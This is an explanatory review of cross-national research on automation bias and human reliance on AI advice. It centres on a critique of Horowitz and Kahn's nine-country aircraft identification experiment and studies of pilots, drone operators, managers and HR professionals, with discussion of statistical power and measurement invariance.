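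Sun and colleagues found partial invariance in the Chinese and American survey of trust in AI. The structure and loadings of their 22-question scale matched in the two countries, but only some of the intercepts did. Relationships between trust and other variables are therefore easier to compare than average levels of trust, which depend on how the researchers treat the mismatched questions.

One reason invariance fails is response style, a person's tendency to use a rating scale in a particular way whatever the question. Some people avoid the ends of a scale and others choose them readily, so two people with the same moderately favourable view of AI might circle 5 and 7 on a seven-point scale. If avoiding the ends is more common in one country than in another, the two countries' average scores will differ even if their attitudes are the same.

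Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, reanalysed a study of 45 countries. The study had found that people in more developed countries reported more intense experiences of love, up to a point, after which the relationship reversed. When the reanalysis allowed for national differences in the use of extreme answers, the standardised coefficient for this curve shrank from −0.29 to −0.14 and could no longer be distinguished from zero. The range of uncertainty only just included zero, so the reanalysis makes the original finding doubtful but does not disprove it.

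Response style can distort the trust score that researchers use to explain a commission-error rate, but it can't directly distort the rate itself, because labelling an aircraft friendly or hostile involves no rating scale. Experiments also have an invariance problem. If participants from one country accept more wrong labels on only two of twenty photographs, they may be less familiar with those aircraft. A general tendency to rely on software should appear across most of the photographs, so researchers need to compare error rates for each photograph as well as in total.

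### Variation between and within countries

People in the same country differ from one another, often far more than countries do. Researchers separate the two by splitting the variance, a measure of how widely results are spread:

total variance = variance between countries + variance within countries

The intraclass correlation is the share that lies between countries:

intraclass correlation = variance between countries / total variance

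Suppose the average commission-error rate is 18% and the standard deviation of the countries' true rates is 3 percentage points. The variance between countries is then 0.03², or 0.0009, while the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome is 0.18 × 0.82, or about 0.148. The intraclass correlation, the ratio of the two, is about 0.6%, so knowing a person's country barely helps predict a single decision. Yet countries one standard deviation above and below the average would have error rates of 21% and 15%, a difference that an armed force handling thousands of recommendations would notice.

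Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, split the variance in this way for stated willingness to use AI, which is not the same as reliance on it. They asked 30,994 people in 35 countries whether they would accept an AI as a companion, a mental-health adviser, a doctor or a teacher for their child. The variance between countries was 0.75 on the log-odds scale and fell to 0.54 when the model included gender, trust in online information and several other personal characteristics.

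Differences between countries and between individuals together accounted for 52% of the variance that these characteristics left unexplained. If the variance among one person's answers has its conventional value for this kind of model, about 3.29, roughly 8% of the unexplained variance was between countries, 44% between people in the same country and 48% between one person's answers. Even so, the highest and lowest countries differed by nearly 30 percentage points after the adjustment.

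Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest culture and institutions as reasons for this gap, but their model includes no measure of either. They also warn that online surveys often contain too many urban, educated and digitally skilled people. The fall from 0.75 to 0.54 does not prove that personal trust explains part of the national difference, because participants rated both their trust and their willingness on scales, and a shared response style could connect the two.

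Other studies remove national differences instead of measuring them. A country fixed effect is a term in a regression that absorbs everything particular to one country. Horowitz and Kahn included one for each country except the United States, which served as the baseline. In simplified form, such a regression is:

switching = country term + effect of AI background + other factors + random error

In an invented example, 15% of people with little AI background switch in country A, and 20% of those with more. In country B the figures are 25% and 30%. The regression compares people only with others in their own country, so it estimates the effect of AI background as 5 points. Its term for country B is 10 points higher than its term for country A. Those 10 points could come from culture, translation, the polling firm, the fieldwork date or anything else that differs between the countries, and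 the regression can't separate these causes. A researcher therefore can't use the 5-point effect to explain why the countries differ.

Adding a score for national culture to the same regression would not help, because everyone in a country has the same score and the country term already absorbs it. To test a cultural explanation, researchers have to leave out the country terms and compare the countries themselves, which leaves only nine observations, one per country, despite the thousands of participants.

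### Enough answers and enough countries

The design of the nine-country experiment gives a rough idea of how small a difference such a study could detect. About 1,000 people in each country completed ten rounds each, or about 10,000 rounds per country. The experimenters randomly assigned each round to one of nine conditions, two of which included wrong advice from an AI, so about 2,200 rounds per country had such advice. If the first answer was right in about half of these, as in the practice rounds, each country had about 1,100 usable rounds, in which wrong advice could cause a commission error.

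Suppose the commission-error rate is 18% in one country and 23% in another. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one sample to the next, is:

√[(0.18 × 0.82 + 0.23 × 0.77) / 1,100] = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two countries at the usual 5% significance level if the difference were about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance), or 4.8 points. If the true rates were 18% and 20%, it would probably find no significant difference, but that would not show that the countries were the same.

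This calculation treats every trial as independent, although some people contributed several. A person who accepts one wrong label is more likely to accept the next, so the second answer adds less information than one from a new person. Researchers correct for this by multiplying the variance by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here r is the correlation between one person's answers, and m is the number of usable trials from the same person, averaged over trials. With random assignment, m would be about 2, so if r were 0.3, the design effect would be 1.3 and the smallest detectable difference would rise to about 5.5 points.

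Comparing all nine countries with one another involves 36 pairs. Even if every country had the same true rate, about two pairs would differ significantly by chance, and the highest and lowest observed rates would typically be more than 3 points apart. A strict correction for 36 comparisons raises the smallest detectable difference to about 7 points, even before allowing for repeated answers.

Explaining differences by culture is harder still, because the number of countries matters more than the number of people. Suppose a researcher correlates each country's error rate with its cultural tightness, meaning how strict its norms are and how strongly it punishes people for breaking them. The second column below shows the smallest observed correlation that would be significant at the 5% level. The third shows the smallest true correlation that would give the researcher an 80% chance of a significant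 result.

| Countries | Observed correlation needed | True correlation needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 47 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

With nine countries, only a very strong correlation would be likely to reach significance. Leaving out China and Russia because their samples were urban would reduce the number to seven and raise the correlation needed for significance to 0.75. Recruiting another thousand people in each country would make the error rates more precise but would not lower that threshold. A researcher who tried ten cultural scores that were unrelated to each other would also have about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant correlation, even if none of the scores had any real connection with the error rate.

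### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would give the same task to soldiers, officials and members of the public in several countries. It could use invented aircraft types, so that nobody began with an advantage, and train everyone until they identified 80% correctly without help. To measure commission errors, participants would then identify 100 aircraft, see the software's advice, which would be wrong on ten, and give a final answer. To measure omission errors, they would monitor a display while the software alerted them to only 90 of 100 events, and a comparison group in each country would monitor the same display without the software.

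Advice that is right 90% of the time is realistic but leaves few errors to study. Wrong advice would contradict about eight of each participant's correct first answers. If the correlation between one person's errors were 0.2, the study would need about 300 people from each occupation in each country to detect a 5-point difference in commission errors between two countries. It would need more than 400 in each group to detect the same difference in omission errors, if those were as common as in Skitka's simulated flights. Recruiting that many air-defence operators would be difficult, so the military samples might have to include soldiers from other branches.

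Additional participants should receive the same advice labelled as coming from a human colleague. If people in one country accepted more wrong advice from both sources, they would be more deferential to advice in general. If the gap between the countries were larger for the AI's advice than for the colleague's, that would be better evidence that they differ in automation bias.

The researchers should also recruit two separate samples of the public in each country, through different firms but in the same weeks. If two samples of Swedes differed as much as Swedes and Japanese did, the national difference would not be credible. Any questionnaire should include short scenarios with identical wording in every country, as Yankouskaya and colleagues recommend, because the answers would help show whether people understood the questions the same way.

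Before collecting data, the researchers would register which countries they planned to compare, how they would calculate each country's error rate, and how large a difference would matter in practice. They would also commit to publishing every country's estimate with its range of uncertainty. Otherwise they could search 36 pairs of countries for a striking contrast, or include country terms in a regression and never report them.

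Testing the public, officials and soldiers in each country would help to locate the source of any difference. If all three groups in one country accepted more of the software's errors than their counterparts elsewhere, the cause would probably be something they shared as citizens, such as schooling or familiarity with AI. If only the soldiers did, their recruitment, training or doctrine would be a likelier cause. Researchers could test such explanations by randomly assigning half of each group to a lesson on how the software fails. If the lesson reduced the gap between two countries' soldiers, the armed force that accepted more errors would have a remedy, even if the cause of the gap was still unknown.

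## The nine-country aircraft identification experiment

The existing study closest to this design is Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, run in 2022 and published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. About 1,000 adults took part in each of nine countries: the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, Russia and China. The Russian and Chinese samples covered urban areas only.

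Horowitz and Kahn wanted countries from different regions, with different political systems and AI industries of different strength. In a 2021 Stanford University ranking, five of the nine were in the top ten for AI, and Japan, France and Sweden were in the top 20. Russia ranked lower, but its government had declared that it wanted to lead the field. The experiment provides no evidence about countries with little AI industry and no such ambitions.

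### Ten rounds with an unreliable adviser

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an adversary's. They could tell by checking the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail against a guide. In five practice rounds they had no time limit, saw the whole aircraft and learned after each answer whether it was right.

Ten test rounds followed, five easier and five harder. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft, and the experimenters partly or completely hid some of its features. After the first answer, participants saw a message with a recommendation from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The message described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In about one in nine rounds,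 they received no recommendation and could not change their answer.

The experimenters decided at random whether each recommendation was right or wrong, so the advice was no better than chance. Participants could not have known this. The experimenters gave feedback in the practice rounds but do not report giving any in the test rounds.

### How often people changed their answers

In the 80,158 rounds with advice, participants changed their first answer 23% of the time. This figure includes rounds in which the advice agreed with them. Because there were two possible answers and the advice was right at random, it contradicted the first answer in about half of these rounds, regardless of the participant's skill. If participants rarely changed an answer that the advice had confirmed, they switched in about 46% of the rounds in which it contradicted them.

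The preprint of the study (2023) contains a regression for the rounds with AI advice. It gives these effects on switching, each with the other factors held constant:

| Factor | Change in switching after AI advice |
|---|---|
| Harder instead of easier round | +3.5 percentage points |
| AI described as extensively tested instead of still in testing | +1.7 |
| Each additional right answer in practice | −1.1 |
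| Woman instead of man | +3.5 |
| Each additional level of education | +0.7 |

It makes sense that participants relied on advice more in the harder rounds, where they could see less of the aircraft. Understandably, those who got every practice round wrong also switched answers after AI advice more often (over 25% of the time) than those with a perfect practice score (18%). Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence.

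Much of that confidence came from luck. The standard deviation of the practice scores was 1.21, and it would have been about 1.12 if everyone had guessed. Chance therefore explains roughly four-fifths of the variation in scores. A participant who got all five answers right could expect to get only about 62% right over many more such rounds.

When the message described the adviser as extensively tested, people switched their answers most often on the advice of the human analyst, but when it described the adviser as still in testing, they switched more often on the advice of the AI. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to a human who is still learning and liable to make mistakes.

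Another regression in the preprint, on all rounds, may overstate people's preference for AI. Its coefficient is much larger, at 4.5 percentage points, but its 90,160 observations include about 10,000 rounds in which nobody received advice or could switch. If the regression counts those as rounds without a switch, they lower the switching rate used as the comparison for AI advice. That alone would produce a coefficient of 4 to 5 points, even if people followed humans and AI equally often.

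The results on trust are harder to interpret. The experimenters measured trust by asking participants whether they agreed with seven statements about AI. About 46% agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, and 43% that it is dangerous. Describing the AI as extensively tested clearly increased switching among people with above-median trust but made little difference among the others. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people have to trust AI in general before evidence about a particular system affects them.

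They also conclude that people with more favourable attitudes to AI are more likely to follow it. However, in their regression on AI background, attitudes to AI have a negative coefficient, significant only at the 10% level. Participants also answered these questions after the ten rounds, so their experience with the adviser may have influenced their answers.

### Why switching is not automation bias

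Horowitz and Kahn use switching as their main measure and treat more switching as more automation bias. But participants who switched may have been correcting a mistake. The published totals allow a rough estimate of how many switches might have been corrections. If first answers in the test were right 53% of the time, as in the practice rounds, the advice would contradict about 26 or 27 right answers and 23 or 24 wrong ones in 100 rounds. If people then switched 46% of the time without being able to tell good advice from bad, they would change about 12 right answers to wrong ones and correct about 11 mistakes, so nearly half the switches would be beneficial.

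It is also unclear how much participants should have relied on the AI. Someone who had been guessing during practice, and then read that an AI had undergone extensive testing, had good reason to follow it. Given what participants had been led to believe, a switching rate of 23% may be too low. But the AI's advice was worthless on average, which only the experimenters knew, so switching was unwarranted unless something in the picture supported it.

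*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which repeated the experiment with cadets at the US military academy at West Point, reports that one of the three features was completely hidden in the harder rounds, so participants could not verify the advice. Under the definition by Jovchevski and colleagues, an error counts as automation bias only if a trained person could have recognised evidence against the recommendation. Many errors in the harder half of the experiment would not count, but the overall switching rate includes both halves.

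One figure in the preprint's appendix comes closer to measuring appropriate reliance. It covers only switches that turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, and shows the share that were corrections. Among participants with poor practice scores, this share rose from about 50% at the lowest levels of AI background to nearly 70% at the highest. People who were guessing would get about 50% by switching at random, so the higher share suggests that participants who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to follow it. However, few participants had both a high AI background and a poor practice score, so the result of nearly 70% comes from a small sample.

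In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues combined the cadets with 702 young, university-educated participants from the nine countries and analysed 870 easier rounds in which the AI was wrong. Less encouragingly, AI background did not predict who followed the wrong advice. However, they tested only whether the tendency to follow it rose or fell steadily with AI background, so they could have missed a rise followed by a fall.

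### The AI background curve

A rise followed by a fall is the best-known result of the nine-country experiment. Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's AI background from 0 to 1 on three components:

- Knowledge, with a weight of one fifth, came from two quiz questions. One asked which types of AI exist, and the right answer was supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. Only 25 of about 9,000 people got both questions fully right.
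- Familiarity, with a weight of two fifths, depended on how people had encountered the subject, from hearing about it in the news to working in AI research.
- Experience, also with a weight of two fifths, combined programming experience with the use of applications such as translation programs and digital assistants, and whether people recognised that these applications use AI.

The average score was 0.23, and a quarter of participants scored above 0.31. The preprint gives the predicted rate of switching after AI advice at different points on each scale:

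| Scale | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| AI background (all three) | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little ability overestimate their ability. They say that people who know almost nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little think they understand it and trust it too much, and those who know a lot have learned its limits.

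The equation behind the last row is:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289x − 1.547x²

Here x is a person's AI background, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of switching divided by the probability of not switching. The coefficients come from the preprint. The predicted switching rate peaks where x = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42.

The decline after the peak is less certain than it looks in the table. The equation gives 16% only at a score of 1, but the highest score in the preprint's summary of the data is 0.86. At that score the equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background. The predicted rate falls below theirs only at scores above 0.83, and hardly any participants scored that high.

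The position of the peak is also uncertain. In the simple averages, which don't control for other factors, switching peaked near a score of 0.2, about the typical participant's score. The regression puts the peak at 0.42, a score that only about a tenth of participants would have exceeded if the scores were normally distributed. The squared term also forces the fitted curve to be symmetrical around its peak. Even if switching rose and then levelled off, as the article's abstract describes, the regression could produce a negative squared term.

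Missing answers may also have affected the curve. The regression uses only 26,214 of the 39,903 rounds in which participants saw AI advice. It requires scores for political ideology, which about 2,000 people lacked, and for trust in AI, which about 1,600 lacked. People who answer "don't know" to questions about AI probably know little about it, so many of the missing participants may belong at the low end of the curve. If people in some countries were less willing to state their politics, the curve depends more heavily on the other countries.

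### Other explanations for the curve

Skill at a task affects reliance differently from knowledge of AI. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts tend to reject even good advice, while novices accept even poor advice. This suggests that reliance falls as expertise grows, without first rising. In the aircraft experiment, people who had done better in practice switched less, which fits that pattern.

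Both findings can be true, because a programmer with a high AI background may know nothing about aircraft. But the research on experts shows why a low switching rate is ambiguous. People at the top of the AI background scale may have switched less because they recognised bad advice, or because they were overconfident in their own answers.

The rise at the low end could come partly from careless responses. A participant who rushes through the survey will usually keep the first answer, and may also tick few boxes in a list of applications. That person would have a low AI background score and a low switching rate without being wary of AI. Researchers could check this by excluding people who answered unusually fast.

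The curve may also reflect how people treat advice in general. In the preprint's main text, Horowitz and Kahn fit it only to rounds with AI advice, although they had another 40,255 rounds with advice from a human analyst. If people with a moderate AI background also switched their answers most often after advice from the human analyst, their overconfidence in AI could not explain the curve. Perhaps people who take a moderate interest in new technology are also more open to changing their minds. If the pattern appeared only with AI advice, the Dunning–Kruger explanation would be much more persuasive.

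Similar doubts apply to the claim that people with the least AI background are averse to algorithms. These participants had no evidence that the AI was better than them, so rejecting its advice would not count as aversion. Their predicted switching rate of 20% was also only three points below the overall average. To show aversion, they would have to follow an AI less often than a human adviser with the same description and record.

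### No published ranking of countries

Horowitz and Kahn say the survey was partly meant to compare cultures, but their regressions use country fixed effects, which absorb the differences between countries, and the preprint's main results table omits the estimates for these effects. Neither the preprint's main text nor the journal article's abstract gives a switching rate, a commission-error rate or a ranking for any of the nine countries. The main findings therefore provide no evidence on whether Japanese people, for example, are more or less prone to automation bias than Americans.

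The country terms measure differences in switching, so publishing them would answer only part of the question. A fairer comparison would use each country's commission-error rate after AI advice in the easier rounds. The experiment collected the necessary data, but about 550 usable rounds per country are enough to detect only large differences.

### From persons to countries

The curve allows a prediction of how much nations would differ if AI background were the only cause. To simplify, suppose that a person's reliance is:

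reliance = a + bx − cx²

A country's average reliance is then:

average reliance = a + bm − c(m² + s²)

Here m is the country's average AI background and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much AI background varies within the country. The s² appears because the average of x² equals m² + s². If two countries have the same average AI background, the one with more variation will rely on AI less, because more of its people are far from the middle of the curve.

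With the preprint's coefficients, and a starting point of 20% for people with no AI background, the equation gives these rates for five invented countries:

| Country | Average AI background | Standard deviation | Predicted switching after AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.15 | 22.1% |
| B | 0.23 | 0.15 | 23.0% |
| C | 0.31 | 0.15 | 23.7% |
| D | 0.23 | 0.05 | 23.6% |
| E | 0.23 | 0.25 | 22.0% |

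Country B has the same average and standard deviation as the whole sample, and its predicted rate matches the 23% that the experimenters observed. The other countries' predicted rates are within one percentage point of B's. Countries D and E have the same average as B, but their predicted rates differ by 1.6 points, as much as those of A and C.

AI background probably varied between countries when the experiment took place. The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022) reports that 41% of people in Japan claimed a good understanding of AI, compared with 75% in Russia. Only 32% in Japan said they knew which products and services use AI, compared with 76% in China. These are people's own estimates, and some of the gap may come from differences between countries in modesty or in how people answer survey questions.

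Even a large gap in AI background would have little effect on switching. Kahn and colleagues found an average AI background score of 0.41 among the cadets and 0.25 among comparable members of the public, using a version of the index that weights its three parts equally. For two countries with these averages and the same standard deviation, the curve predicts switching rates about 0.8 percentage points apart. A and C differ by just as much in AI background, but the predicted difference in their switching rates is twice as large because the curve is steeper at lower scores.

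If a country's average AI background is below 0.42, a small rise in everyone's background increases predicted switching, which may surprise a government that hopes to reduce over-reliance by teaching people about AI. The increase would be harmful only if the additional switches were mostly errors, and the appendix figure gives some reason to expect that better-informed people choose more wisely. A course that taught people to recognise wrong advice could reduce commission errors without changing the switching rate.

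These calculations assume that one curve applies in every country and that countries otherwise share the same starting point, a, but either assumption could be wrong. For example, people who know more about AI might switch slightly more often within each country, while countries with more AI might have lower switching rates overall because their schools and newspapers pay more attention to its failures. Country averages would then fall as AI background rose, even though individuals with more AI background switched more often than others in their country. The regression cannot detect this pattern because the country terms absorb it.

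If the nine countries really did differ by five or ten points in switching, differences in AI background could explain only a small part of the gap. Most of it would have to come from other differences between the national samples. The size of the gap could also change with the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. Participants in this experiment had seconds to label a drawing and were not accountable for their answers, whereas an official who signs a benefit decision may have to defend it in court.

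## Pilots, managers and chatbot users compared across countries

Differences in AI background would explain only small gaps between the countries in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment. Other researchers have looked for an explanation in culture, and several use the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who surveyed attitudes to work and scored countries on a few dimensions.

### Deference to authority

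Power distance, one of these dimensions, is the degree to which people accept that some have more power than others. Where it is high, juniors tend not to question their seniors' decisions. For example, a copilot who notices that the captain is descending too early might stay silent.

Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues, in *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, describe surveys of pilots in more than 20 countries. They began studying national culture after courses that taught Western crews to prevent and catch errors worked less well with pilots elsewhere. Pilots from countries with high power distance were more positive about automation and more likely to report using it under all circumstances. The size of these national differences, reported by Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt in 1997, surprised the researchers.

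Their explanation can be set out as an argument:

1. In countries with high power distance, people question their superiors less.
2. Pilots there regard the computer as a high-ranking member of the crew.
3. They therefore question the computer less and accept more of its recommendations, including wrong ones.

People in countries with high power distance question superiors less, almost by definition. The weak point of the argument is the idea that pilots there see the computer as a superior, which Helmreich and colleagues only suggest. A captain could just as well see the computer as a subordinate, and in a country with high power distance he might then overrule it more readily than a captain elsewhere would.

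The survey results fit the argument at first sight. Seventeen countries appear in the charts for both power distance and attitudes to automation, and the two rankings correlate at 0.76, where 1 would mean an identical order. The seven countries where pilots accepted hierarchy most (Cyprus, Malaysia, Mexico, South Korea, Brazil, Taiwan and the Philippines) also have the seven highest automation scores.

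Within those seven countries, the correlation is about zero (−0.04), and among the other ten it is only 0.18. Filipino pilots accepted hierarchy the most but rank sixth for automation. Swiss pilots have the lowest automation score, although they accepted hierarchy more than pilots in eight of the other countries did. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from the difference between the two groups of countries. The other ten are all in western Europe or are the United States, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. The groups differ in power distance, but they may also differ in aircraft, training and how people use rating scales.

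The survey also recorded what pilots said about automation and did not observe how they acted when the automation was wrong. In the simulator trial with the false engine-fire message, pilots' questionnaire answers contradicted what they had just done in the cockpit.

### The same argument in a drone simulation

Chien, Lewis and colleagues, in *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, observed behaviour directly. They had 360 students supervise five simulated drones, 120 each from one university in the United States, one in Taiwan and one in Turkey. Whenever a drone reached its destination, the student saw a low-resolution image and had to decide whether it contained a particular target. A "target finder" gave one of three signals:

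- A red border meant that the marked object was probably the target.
- A yellow border meant that it might be.
- A green border meant that there was probably no target.

Students could attack, declare the scene safe, or wait three seconds for a sharper image before deciding. After each decision, they learned whether it was right. The red and green signals were right 80% of the time. The yellow signal was right 80% of the time for some students and 20% for others. Each student completed two ten-minute sessions. In one of them the drones flew twice as fast, so decisions came more often.

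| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstede's score for power distance | 40 | 58 | 66 |
| Hofstede's score for uncertainty avoidance | 46 | 69 | 85 |
| Trust in automation before the task (scale of 1 to 5) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
| Sharper images requested, per decision | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Right decisions | 82% | 80% | 76% |

The three groups of students did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with the red and yellow alarms overall. This does not support the idea that power distance makes people defer to the machine, which predicts that the Turkish students would agree most often and the Americans least. Country accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation that other factors left unexplained, compared with 1.9% for the speed of the drones. Students agreed with the alarms more when they were busier.

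The groups did differ in which alarms they accepted. Turkish students agreed with correct alarms less often than the other two groups did, and rejected false alarms less often than the Americans did. After the target finder's first mistake, the Turkish students also followed its wrong signals more than the other two groups did. Country accounted for about 2% of the variation in this last measure.

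These results resemble the invented example in which two groups of analysts switched equally often but one made more errors. A deferential person would accept more alarms, both correct and incorrect. The Turkish students accepted fewer correct ones, so they seem to have had more trouble telling good signals from bad. That could be because they requested fewer sharp images or had less practice at such tasks.

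Taiwan is also a problem for the argument. On most measures its students behaved like the Americans, even though its power-distance score is much closer to Turkey's than to that of the United States.

Each country was represented by only one university, so the differences might equally be between universities. The Turkish group was 79% female and the others 67%. The statistical tests also appear to treat each student's two sessions as coming from different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

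### Discomfort with uncertainty

Uncertainty avoidance is the degree to which people feel threatened by uncertain or unknown situations. In Hofstede's theory, people with high uncertainty avoidance tend to prefer clear instructions and predictable events.

Two opposite predictions follow from this. People who dislike uncertainty may welcome a clear recommendation because it ends their doubt, in which case they will accept more of the software's errors. But software that is sometimes wrong also creates uncertainty, so they may distrust it and check it more. Which prediction is right depends on whether people find it more uncomfortable to decide alone or to depend on a fallible machine.

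The drone experiment does not clearly support either prediction. Turkey has the highest uncertainty-avoidance score of the three countries, and its students trusted automation least, as people worried about a fallible machine would, but they also checked its signals least. Taiwan scores well above the United States, yet its students checked about as often as the Americans overall. The Taiwanese students checked more when the target finder was reliable (0.55 requests per decision) than when it was not (0.47), which is hard to explain as a response to uncertainty.

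Chien and colleagues also used a theory that divides societies into cultures of dignity, face and honour. In honour cultures, for which Turkey was their example, people guard their reputations and are slow to trust strangers. They correctly predicted that Americans, their example of a dignity culture, would begin with the most trust. They also predicted that Turkish students would monitor the automation more closely than Americans, but the Turkish students monitored it less closely. In their introduction, they nevertheless describe the findings on culture as largely consistent with their hypotheses.

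Helmreich and colleagues could reproduce Hofstede's dimension among pilots only after they redefined it. Their version measures whether people believe that every situation needs a written procedure and that nobody should break an organisation's rules. Pilots from Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines scored highest, and those from Britain, Ireland and the United States scored very low.

On this definition, the effect on automation bias depends on what the rules require. A pilot who always follows procedure will catch more of the computer's errors if the procedure is to check it against the instruments, and fewer if the procedure is to follow the computer. The survey can't separate this attitude from power distance, because pilots in Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines score high on both.

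### Strict norms and government endorsement

Cultural tightness, the strictness of a society's norms and of its punishment for breaking them, leads to a more specific argument:

1. In a tight society, people expect to pay a price for departing from what others think proper.
2. Using the advice of an AI is what others think proper.
3. People in tight societies therefore rely on AI more, especially if the government has endorsed it.

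The second premise has to be true of the particular workplace. If an office expects its staff to verify every recommendation, a tight culture should make them verify more. So tightness alone does not predict whether people will accept errors.

*Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making* (Cerar, Minbaeva and Nell, 2026) tested the argument with 172 managers in seven countries, who read short descriptions of a situation (vignettes) and said how they would respond. Managers in tighter cultures relied more on the AI's advice, and government endorsement of AI increased their reliance further. Copenhagen Business School's summary of the research, *Why do managers across countries differ in their reliance on AI?*, attributes the effect of endorsement to the clearly defined rules, hierarchies and norms of these societies.

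This is the most direct evidence that a cultural trait affects reliance on AI, but it comes from only 172 managers in a few countries. With an average of 25 managers per country, the estimates of each country's reliance are rough. Managers from the same country also share much besides its norms, so the sample provides less information about culture than 172 unrelated people would. If 5% of the variance in their answers lay between countries, the sample would provide about as much information as 79 independent participants.

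With seven countries, only a very strong correlation between tightness and average reliance would be statistically significant. Tight countries might also differ from loose ones in wealth, industry or experience with AI, and seven countries are too few to separate many such influences. The stronger effect of endorsement in tight cultures is more informative, because a general national habit of agreeing with advice would not explain it.

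The published abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. If the AI gave better strategic advice than the managers could have found themselves, the managers in loose cultures were the ones who made a mistake by ignoring it.

### Trust that does not match behaviour

In the drone experiment, the Turkish students reported the least trust but made the most errors of over-reliance. This is a counterexample to what researchers often expect, which is that countries with more trust in AI will rely on it more.

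*From OECD to India* (Agrawal et al., 2023) reports another mismatch. The study compared 351 people from countries in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states, with 302 people in India. In simulated military or rescue missions, participants had 30 seconds to choose among three options to limit casualties or save lives. An AI advised them in one mission and a human expert in the other.

The choice was between the option with the best average result and the option with the best chance of helping anyone at all. In a hypothetical example, one rescue plan is certain to save three people, while another has a 50% chance of saving eight and otherwise saves nobody. The riskier plan saves four people on average, but many people would choose the certain one. The researchers had the advisers recommend both kinds of option equally often.

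Indian participants trusted the human adviser's abilities more than the AI's, while OECD participants trusted the AI's more. Both groups still followed the two advisers about equally often. Most research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject machines in favour of humans, has used Western participants. The OECD result is evidence against this tendency being a Western habit.

The experiment cannot establish which group was more prone to automation bias, because neither rescue plan in the dilemma is simply wrong. The researchers also did not record participants' first answers, so they can't tell whether participants relied on the system or already agreed with it. They recruited the two samples on different websites, Prolific and Mechanical Turk, whose users may differ in motivation and experience with experiments. An average for the OECD also combines countries whose people may behave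 quite differently.

The two samples differed more in how they assigned responsibility. Both accepted a good deal of it, but Indian participants also assigned much to the AI, its programmer and its seller, which OECD participants were reluctant to do. In Skitka's simulated flights, students who felt that following the aid made them less responsible also made more commission errors. The Indian participants did not take less responsibility than the OECD participants, so there is no reason to expect the same effect among them.

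Trust can also depend on the stakes. Hinojosa, Medeiros and colleagues (2024), in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision making*, surveyed 1,921 people in 20 countries. People with a better understanding of statistics trusted algorithms less in high-stakes decisions but trusted familiar algorithms more in low-stakes ones. A country with good statistical education might therefore rank high in trust of everyday software but low in trust of software that selects military targets.

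### Recruiters and bankers who ignored good advice

Most of these comparisons use students or online volunteers, but Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking, about half in Germany and half in Italy. Their study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI. They ran the experiment in 2023 for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

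The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if that person had done more sums or repaid more. One group decided alone. Another received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from an AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The experimenters told participants how each AI treated gender and nationality, and warned them that relying on the biased one could lead them to discriminate.

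Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. But even when the AI graded one applicant two levels higher overall than the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. They did not follow the fair AI more than the biased one, and on average earned no more than people who decided alone. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

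The biased AI nevertheless changed who succeeded. People who decided alone tended to prefer women to men with similar profiles. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the biased AI people discriminated against women instead. Even people who reject most advice can produce a biased result if the advice pushes many close decisions in the same direction. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

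Whether following the biased AI was a mistake depends on whether decisions are judged by accuracy alone or also by fairness. The biased AI predicted performance in the two tasks more accurately than the fair AI did (about 92% against 85%), and the experiment paid people for picking good performers. Someone who followed it for the money was using good predictions but also treating women and Italians unfairly.

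The results do not include a separate rate of following advice for each country, but researchers could calculate these rates from the public data and use them to test a prediction. Among Helmreich's pilots, Italians accepted hierarchy more than Germans did and were also more positive about automation. If the argument from power distance is right and holds outside the cockpit, Italian professionals should follow the AI more than German professionals do.

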